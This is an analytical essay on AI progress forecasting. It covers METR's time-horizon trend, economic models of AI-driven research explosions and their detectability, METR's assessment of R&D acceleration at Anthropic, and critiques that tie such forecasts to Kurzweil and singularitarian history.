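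In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander replies to the S-curve forecasters that people who expect a trend to stop should either explain its causes or accept Lindy's law. He also cites birth rates, which the United Nations projected would level off in country after country but which kept falling. The argument is good, but it supports the long trend more strongly than the recent one. The faster pace on METR's graph is only about three years old, so by Lindy's law it has roughly a one-in-four chance of ending within a year, twice the risk for the seven-year trend.

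So far, people who expected too little progress have made larger errors than those who expected too much. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

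### When AI does the research

None of these curves contains a reason for progress to speed up. Economists' models of research supply one:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

In this model, the growth rate of AI software quality, A, is A^(−β) · E^λ, where E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, every doubling of quality halves the growth rate.

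While people do the research, a company can keep progress steady by hiring. The growth rate stays constant if E^λ rises as fast as A^β. This is one way to explain the straight lines on log scales. If AI takes over all of the research, effort is proportional to the quality of the software, E = kA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is k^λ. Every doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last. If λ is larger, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, and A becomes infinite at a definite date:

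T = 1 / ((λ − β) · c · A₀^(λ−β))

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) uses central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from work by Chan and others. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If software quality is initially growing at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant, the first four doublings take 3.9, 3.0, 2.3 and 1.8 months, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to less than 17 months. Chan and co-authors treat the end of that period as the point where the model breaks down.

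By the same estimates, researchers must put in 2^(β/λ) times the effort, or about 65% more, to keep up the pace after software quality doubles, because new ideas become harder to find. In Bloom's data, the figure for computer chips was about 15%. Both are below the 100% at which progress would stay steady once AI does all the research.

The result is sensitive to λ. At λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually expect a speedup of less than two times, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, it is just below β, and there is no explosion.

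It also disappears if research depends on chips as much as on labour and the supply of chips is fixed. AI can multiply only the labour, so the exponent on its contribution falls by half, to 0.70, well below β. The pace of progress would then depend on growth in the supply of chips. Li and colleagues proved that if every improvement takes a fixed time to put into use, software quality stays finite at every date, however short the delay. With their estimates, the logarithm of quality rises by about 39% in each delay period, which is double exponential growth, the shape Kurzweil claimed for computing.

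### How soon anyone could tell

Li and colleagues also asked how early an observer could recognise such an explosion. In their version of the model, improvements arrive at random moments, each raising software quality by the same percentage. The observer knows the starting rate and sees every improvement, and has to decide whether improvements are arriving at a constant rate or ever faster. The number of improvements needed is about

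n = (12z²)^(1/3) · L^(−2/3)

where L is how much each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate, and z depends on the acceptable risk of error. For a 5% risk, z is 1.645. With the estimates above and a starting pace of one doubling in 4.5 months, the formula gives the following.

| Each improvement raises quality by | Improvements needed | Months before the observer can tell | Months left on average |
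|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | 29 | 11 | 6 |
| 100% | 8 | 17 | 2 |

(The last row is rough because the formula is accurate only when each improvement is small.) An observer has most of a year's warning if progress comes from many small steps, but if it comes from a few breakthroughs, the evidence arrives when most of the time has gone. Real observers would need longer, since they see released models and published papers instead of every idea, and do not know the starting rate exactly. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. They also found that uncertainty about the date does not shrink relative to the time remaining. An observer who is uncertain by half of the remaining time with a year to go will still be uncertain by half of it with a month to go.

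### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for signs of acceleration. They studied internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the result: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

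The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The team measured capability with Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, so "twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year. Nobody knows whether a point represents the same gain in capability at every level. Outsiders cannot check much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

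In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on the progress it expected from future models.

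Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply for researchers. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
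2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments on chips. If the two matter equally, doubling the pace with the same chips takes four times the labour, so the researchers' labour must have become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure has to keep rising. Cotra's guess for October was about ten.

Anthropic's employees informally estimate their speed-up at about 12 times, which fits well. A more cautious calculation gives much less. In July, METR (2026) considered a case in which AI lets researchers write eight times as much code. If coding took half their time before, and other work doesn't get faster, their productivity rises 2.8-fold (the square root of 8). The figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps most with the least important code. By Cotra's steps, a 2.8-fold rise in labour makes algorithms improve about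 1.7 times as fast and overall progress roughly 1.4 times as fast. That matches METR's lower estimate, which includes other companies' models. The July figures may be too low for October, though, because AI also helps with work other than coding and the models had improved by then.

Cotra thought the acceleration could feed on itself and that naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) came to a similar view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and put the finding several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline, even though that scenario had predicted faster growth in time horizons for 2025 than occurred. METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

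METR compared two periods and found a faster average pace in the second, which began in October 2025. That result fits either a single rise to a new steady pace or a curve that is still steepening, and the two lead to very different forecasts for 2027. To distinguish them, outsiders would need to see how the pace changed within the past year. If Cotra is right that ideas are running out faster, even a steady pace would mean that AI's contribution is still growing, because Anthropic cannot hire people quickly enough to compensate.

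## Whether the singularity's reputation explains distrust of AI safety graphs

Most critics of METR's graph question how METR took its measurements. Other writers object to the origins of such forecasts, which they trace to Kurzweil, Vinge and the singularitarians. If people distrust the graphs mainly because of that history, better measurements will do little to persuade them.

### From motives to method

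Gebru and Torres make the broadest connection. In a 2024 paper they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The paper is about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of task. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents it as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres trace the goal back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement through transhumanism, and urge researchers to build well-defined systems with a limited purpose instead. Globaia's guide to the paper lists Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as the leading figures of singularitarianism.

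This is a claim about motives, and a company with bad motives can still reach its goal by the date a graph implies. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to the paper, also questions whether a label for such a loosely connected group of beliefs is very informative.

Fisher and Severini, who write about forecasts more directly, call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists", and separate those who think this inevitable from those who think it only likely. They say both groups rely on three arguments that Vinge had made by 1993: technology accelerates, machines will improve machines, and competitors will not hold back. They find the influence of these arguments easiest to see among company leaders. Altman wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything", and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, treated exponential growth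 as beyond doubt. Fisher and Severini also criticise sceptics, saying that Modis's faith in S-curves needs as much justification as Kurzweil's faith in exponentials.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the science journalist Adam Becker calls Kurzweil "the public face of a movement" and argues that he mistook a logarithmic view of history for an exponential trend. Becker illustrates this with a game from the critic Chuck Klosterman, in which players name one real person from each century, working backwards. Most people manage the last few centuries easily but get stuck somewhere before 1500, though plenty of people were alive then. Becker also says that none of the important advances he lists as missing from Kurzweil's chart, such as gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the railway, fits the pattern.

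That is a good objection to a chart of milestones, but it doesn't apply to a graph of dated test results like METR's, which had been public for about a month when the book came out.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna read through the AI 2027 scenario in *AGI*, an episode of their podcast (Bender and Hanna, 2025), and called its authors "TESCREALists". They mocked its explanation that the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 came largely from extending straight lines on graphs of computing, algorithms and test scores. Hanna saw no point in debating people whose every assumption seemed absurd, and Bender said she and Hanna would ridicule the authors instead.

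They still raised several checkable points. Hanna asked where the scenario got its figures for future training compute, since Microsoft and others seemed to be cutting back their data centre plans. Bender complained that it reduced a computer science degree to the grammar of programming languages and left out testing and algorithm design. Events have weakened both objections. Companies bought far more AI computing power in 2025 than in 2024, and leading models now complete software tasks that take people a working week. Hanna made a better point when she asked what an hour of AI work means. She suggested that it must refer to the time a person with the right expertise would need, which is how METR defines it. Many of the graph's admirers got this wrong.

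### Quiggin's argument about demand

In October 2026, Quiggin answered current claims with a 21-year-old book review. The post's subtitle, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", is a joke about the record of such forecasts, but the review itself makes an economic argument that does not depend on Kurzweil's record.

Quiggin first published it on the group blog Crooked Timber, under a shortened name. John Q (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, was unimpressed by Kurzweil's hopes for biotechnology and nanotechnology, and took only the appeal to Moore's law seriously. If computing keeps getting cheaper, the effect on the economy depends on how much more of it people buy. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, ε. In the simplest version, the quantity q that people buy depends on the price p as

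q = p^(−ε)

Total spending is price times quantity:

pq = p^(1−ε)

If the price of computing falls by 99% and ε is 1.2, people buy about 250 times as much computing and spend 2.5 times as much on it. Computing then takes up a growing share of the economy, and economic growth moves toward the pace of Moore's law. If ε is 0.8, people buy 40 times as much but spend only 40% as much as before. Computing becomes almost free and its share of the economy shrinks, so growth depends mostly on everything else. Growth stays near its usual rate only if ε is very close to 1, which economists call a knife-edge condition.

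In 2005, Quiggin thought the elasticity was slightly above 1. He concluded that the singularity was still best treated as science fiction, but that the chance of extremely fast growth was worth planning for. John Q (2012) saw little need to change the text in *Singularity review repost*. When Quiggin introduced it again in November 2026, he wrote that the elasticity had been so close to 1 for decades that computing's share of the economy had hardly changed.

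Recent purchases of AI chips suggest a higher elasticity. Between 2024 and 2025, price-performance nearly doubled and companies bought about three times as much computing power. If falling prices alone had caused this, the elasticity would be about 1.7. But companies bought chips because they expected future customers, and Quiggin asks whether those customers will pay enough. If they don't, he expects data-centre construction to stop and investors to lose most of their money. That would flatten the graph of training compute regardless of Kurzweil's reputation.

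### Did Bostrom's surveys hide the old assumptions?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used expert surveys in place of Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments for a date for the singularity. Fisher and Severini's most specific charge is that singularitarian ideas were so common among AI researchers that they probably shaped the survey answers, and that the surveys then gave those ideas "an air of scientific credibility".

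Their evidence is about who replied to the surveys. Most of the people invited did not, and someone who thinks human-level AI is a silly subject is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about it. About 68% of the replies came from participants in conferences organized by the people who ran the surveys.

The survey's separate results make it possible to estimate how much this mattered. Müller and Bostrom reported a median for each of their four groups:

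| Group | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Conference on artificial general intelligence | 2040 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2048 |
| Greek association for AI | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 2050 |
| All replies together | 2040 |

Attendees of a conference about human-level AI were the largest group, and they expected it ten years sooner than the most-cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom's recruitment therefore probably made the combined date about a decade earlier. This supports Fisher and Severini on selection, though only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied, and those 29 may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

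Katja Grace and colleagues later ran much broader surveys. In 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people replied. In 2023 they collected 2,778 replies from researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. They invited researchers whether or not they had shown any interest in human-level AI. They set a harder standard than Müller and Bostrom, asking when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

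The date from the 2016 survey is 21 years later than Bostrom's. The tougher question and the broader invitation could each explain part of the gap, but nobody can separate their effects. The date from the 2023 survey is only seven years later than Bostrom's despite the tougher question, so broader sampling did not make early dates disappear. The biggest change came in the single year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers were apparently reacting to new systems, which is hard to explain if they were repeating a doctrine from the 1990s.

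The surveys' sensitivity to wording turned out to be a more serious weakness. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, instead of every task. The combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks, although occupations are made up of tasks. If wording can move the date by that much, the surveys are poor evidence about timing even when the sample is good.

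If singularitarian ideas had inflated expert opinion, AI experts should have overestimated progress, but they underestimated it in the 18 months of forecasts that Todd scored. Todd checked recent forecasts over short periods, so the result does not rule out inflated expectations among the people who answered Bostrom a decade earlier. It does weaken the assumption that a forecast leans towards optimism because of its intellectual history.

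Fisher and Severini showed that Bostrom's sample was skewed. But their claim about what respondents were thinking is still a guess, because none of these surveys established how people arrived at their dates.

### When ancestry is evidence

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A forecast's history can still be relevant, especially when outsiders cannot check the forecast directly.

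One good reason to trace Aschenbrenner's forecast back to Kurzweil's is that they share an assumption, so an objection to it applies to both. Kurzweil assumed that ability would follow computing power, and Aschenbrenner made the same assumption when he matched powers of ten in computing power to school years. Becker quotes the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that no useful kind of intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. Becker also cites a 2022 study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Brasilia found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Quiggin had used the weather example in 2005 to explain why cheap computing might change less than Kurzweil hoped.

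The finding is solid, but its meaning depends on the units. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where every 400 points of lead multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. If a program gains the same number of points with each doubling of computing, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Someone can honestly call this either diminishing returns or explosive progress. METR's graph has the same problem, since progress that looks exponential in hours is close to a straight line on an index of general capability.

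Repeated past errors are another fair reason for distrust. Several writers have fitted curves that become infinite at a definite date, usually within a few decades of writing. Adams's 1921, Grinchenko's 1981, Panov's 2004, von Foerster's 2026 and the three dates that Valentin2026 drew from METR's data have all passed. The missed dates prove little by themselves, because nothing was ever going to become infinite. But where anyone could measure the growth rate, it did not keep climbing as the date approached. Readers therefore have good reason to doubt another such curve before studying its details.

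History also affects how much weight agreement deserves. Legg's date for human-level AI is close to Kurzweil's, but Legg drew on Kurzweil's book, so the two dates count as less than two independent estimates. The critics' agreement about where forecasts come from is not entirely independent either, because Hanna is director of research at Gebru's institute, and Fisher and Severini cite Gebru and Torres.

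The origins of a claim no longer help in judging it once someone has checked the claim itself. Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for the singularity does not change how long a programmer took to finish one of METR's tasks. If METR's timings are wrong, a critic can show it by timing more programmers. When a forecast relies on judgement, as AI 2027 does in assuming that each doubling takes less time than the last, the forecasters' background and record remain relevant because there is little other evidence to assess it by.

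People also defend the forecasts by citing the reputations of those who believe them. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that nobody should dismiss predictions of imminent superintelligence as the work of charlatans, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously. Relying on their judgement is reasonable for a reader who cannot assess the technical arguments. But whether a measurement is sound does not depend on the reputation of the people associated with it, whether they are AI pioneers or Kurzweil.

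### The old objections and the new graphs

The objections that critics raised against Kurzweil between 2000 and 2017 can be checked against each kind of recent forecast separately, and some still apply.

| Old objection | Training compute | Time horizon | Research-feedback models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected data | Slightly: forecasters choose which models to include | Yes: most tasks are tidy, and a program can check the answers | Yes: companies keep most of the best evidence private |
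| Undefined units | No: an operation is an operation, though its precision varies | Partly: hours are clear, but equal factors may not be equal steps | Yes: software quality has no single agreed measure |
| Charts that must come out straight | No | No | Partly: the chosen exponents determine the curve |
| Missing mechanism | No: bigger budgets and cheaper chips explain the growth | Mostly: no theory says how many hours a given amount of computing buys | No: the equations spell it out |
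| Ignored ceilings | Sometimes: budgets cannot keep growing 2.4-fold a year | Unknown: the data cannot locate a ceiling | In simple versions: scarce chips can prevent an explosion |
| Unfalsifiable dates | No: the 2018 doubling time failed within three years | No: several forecasts have already failed | Partly: small changes in the estimates can remove the date altogether |

The most damaging objection to the milestone charts, that they would have been straight whatever had happened, does not apply to the new graphs. Training compute soon fell well below the trend OpenAI drew in 2018. METR's trend line follows the leading models, so it is unlikely to fall, but it would flatten if new models stopped outperforming earlier ones.

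Every trend graphed in the table could still hit a ceiling. Becker gives an example similar to the airspeed record. When he wrote, nobody had travelled faster than the Apollo 10 crew did in May 1969, at 39,938 km/h, because nobody had found a cheap way to do it. Training compute could stop rising for a similar reason, because most of its growth has come from increased spending. A forecaster who shows the trend without the spending it requires is repeating Kurzweil's mistake.

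Critics and forecasters now disagree less about the mechanism of progress than their language suggests. Becker calls Moore's law an example of diminishing returns because sustaining it took more and more research effort. Economists' models of AI research already include this effect, but the evidence from chips does not settle how strong it is for software.

Forecasters have improved most on dates. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the numerical predictions in their AI 2027 scenario and found that by early 2026 measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months, and the jump from automated programming to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. A preliminary update in July put the pace nearer to 75%.

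Forecasters who grade their own predictions have some choice of method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories also gives 75%, while taking the median gives 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed both figures and based their headline on the lower one. Critics fairly complained of loopholes when Kurzweil graded himself, but the same complaint would be unfair to Lifland and Kokotajlo, who reported that progress had been slower than they predicted.

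The research-feedback models rank worst in the table, and they matter most for predictions of superintelligence within a year or two. A sceptic can therefore accept the graphs of computing and task length but still doubt the fastest forecasts, for reasons similar to those of Modis or Walsh.

### Does reputation cause the distrust?

The singularity's bad reputation may have made people distrust graphs they would otherwise accept, but this is unproven. Showing it would take an experiment in which researchers gave the same graph to several groups of readers, told one group that an AI safety organisation had drawn it, told another that a statistics office had, mentioned Kurzweil to a third, and compared how much each group trusted it. The works discussed here are histories, essays, a book and a podcast, and none of them is a test of this kind.

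The evidence is indirect and mixed. Before discussing the AI 2027 forecast, Bender and Hanna introduced its authors by their connections to the forum LessWrong, and Bender remarked that, given who the authors were, "We should not be surprised." Reputation clearly entered the discussion, but it is much less clear whether it changed the verdict. Bender regards language models as machines that produce synthetic text without understanding it. Someone who believes this would reject a forecast of machines taking over AI research even if its authors had no connection to singularitarians.

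Some of the distrust is political. In an interview with KQED, Bender and Hanna described people who promote AI and people who fear it as two sides of the same coin, and urged listeners to question claims that AI is inevitable. In a passage from their book *The AI Con* quoted in Eye magazine, they object that people who say they care about humanity's future are joining a "mad dash towards ever-larger models" instead of working to cut carbon emissions. Fisher and Severini say that believing in a coming transformation pressures companies to get there first.

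These objections are to the effects of a forecast, and they would be just as strong, possibly stronger, if the forecast were correct. Investors who believe a rising graph of training compute will pay for more chips, which makes the graph rise. A critic who worries about this has a good reason to dislike the graph, but not to doubt its accuracy.

Other critics distrust the forecasts for reasons that don't depend on the forecasts' history. Fithian and Naam, for example, object to how things are measured. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the writer Cal Newport says that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to build superintelligent AI. "Fairy tale" recalls the mockery of the 2000s, but Newport's claim is about what these companies can do, and they could disprove it by building such an AI.

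The best evidence that reputation matters comes from people who say it mattered to them, such as the LessWrong reviewer and the commenter who had avoided the whole subject because of Kurzweil. But both later changed their minds and joined a forum about the subject, so they cannot represent people who stayed away. Reputation may have its largest effect on people who never look at the graphs and never publish a reason.

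### Sceptics who accept the curves

Several prominent sceptics no longer dispute that AI is improving quickly. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving rapidly. They doubt that society will change at the same speed, because people and organisations have to adapt before a new ability makes much difference. They also see AI improving more on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. They think AI may automate AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence would follow.

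The disagreement is therefore about what happens after the graph ends. Kapoor and his co-authors could accept every point METR has plotted and still reject the conclusion that the economy will be unrecognisable by 2030. More capability measurements will not settle that, but data on how quickly companies hand over real work to AI could. Their practical advice also differs. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which would be useful whether change is fast or slow.

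Williams divides the question in much the same way. He breaks the superintelligence view into three expectations: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Each expectation combines a direction with a speed. Williams accepts the direction in his title, so a sceptic can argue about each speed separately. Sceptics could rarely do this in the old debate over the singularity, because Kurzweil's law combined direction and speed in a single claim.

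Scott Aaronson changed his mind more completely. When he wrote *The Singularity Is Far*, he thought human-level machines were a very distant prospect, but he did not dislike the idea. He wrote that if machines asked for rights with originality, humour and wit, people would have to grant them, and that he would "salute our new overlords" if they made humans obsolete. In September 2026, in a post that Tabarrok quotes, he described himself as a sceptic of 2006 who had honestly updated his position. He thought that if the recent news were sent back twenty years, his younger self would plainly have taken it for the beginning of a singularity. He no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

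The test is a good way to hold sceptics to the standards they had before the results came in. It does not show whether Kurzweil's curves were sound. Aaronson did not appeal to those curves, and changed his mind because of what AI could do.

The mood also shifted outside computer science. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told the defence officials and contractors who read Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. In October, the political scientist Henry Farrell had reprinted a favourable review of Becker's book. Farrell (2026) explained in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* that he was too busy that month to write something new, so the reprint is poor evidence that he thought the debate hadn't changed.

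Quiggin's milder verdict in November is more revealing, because he attached it to the same review of Kurzweil, unchanged. He was watching whether customers would keep buying more computing as it got cheaper.
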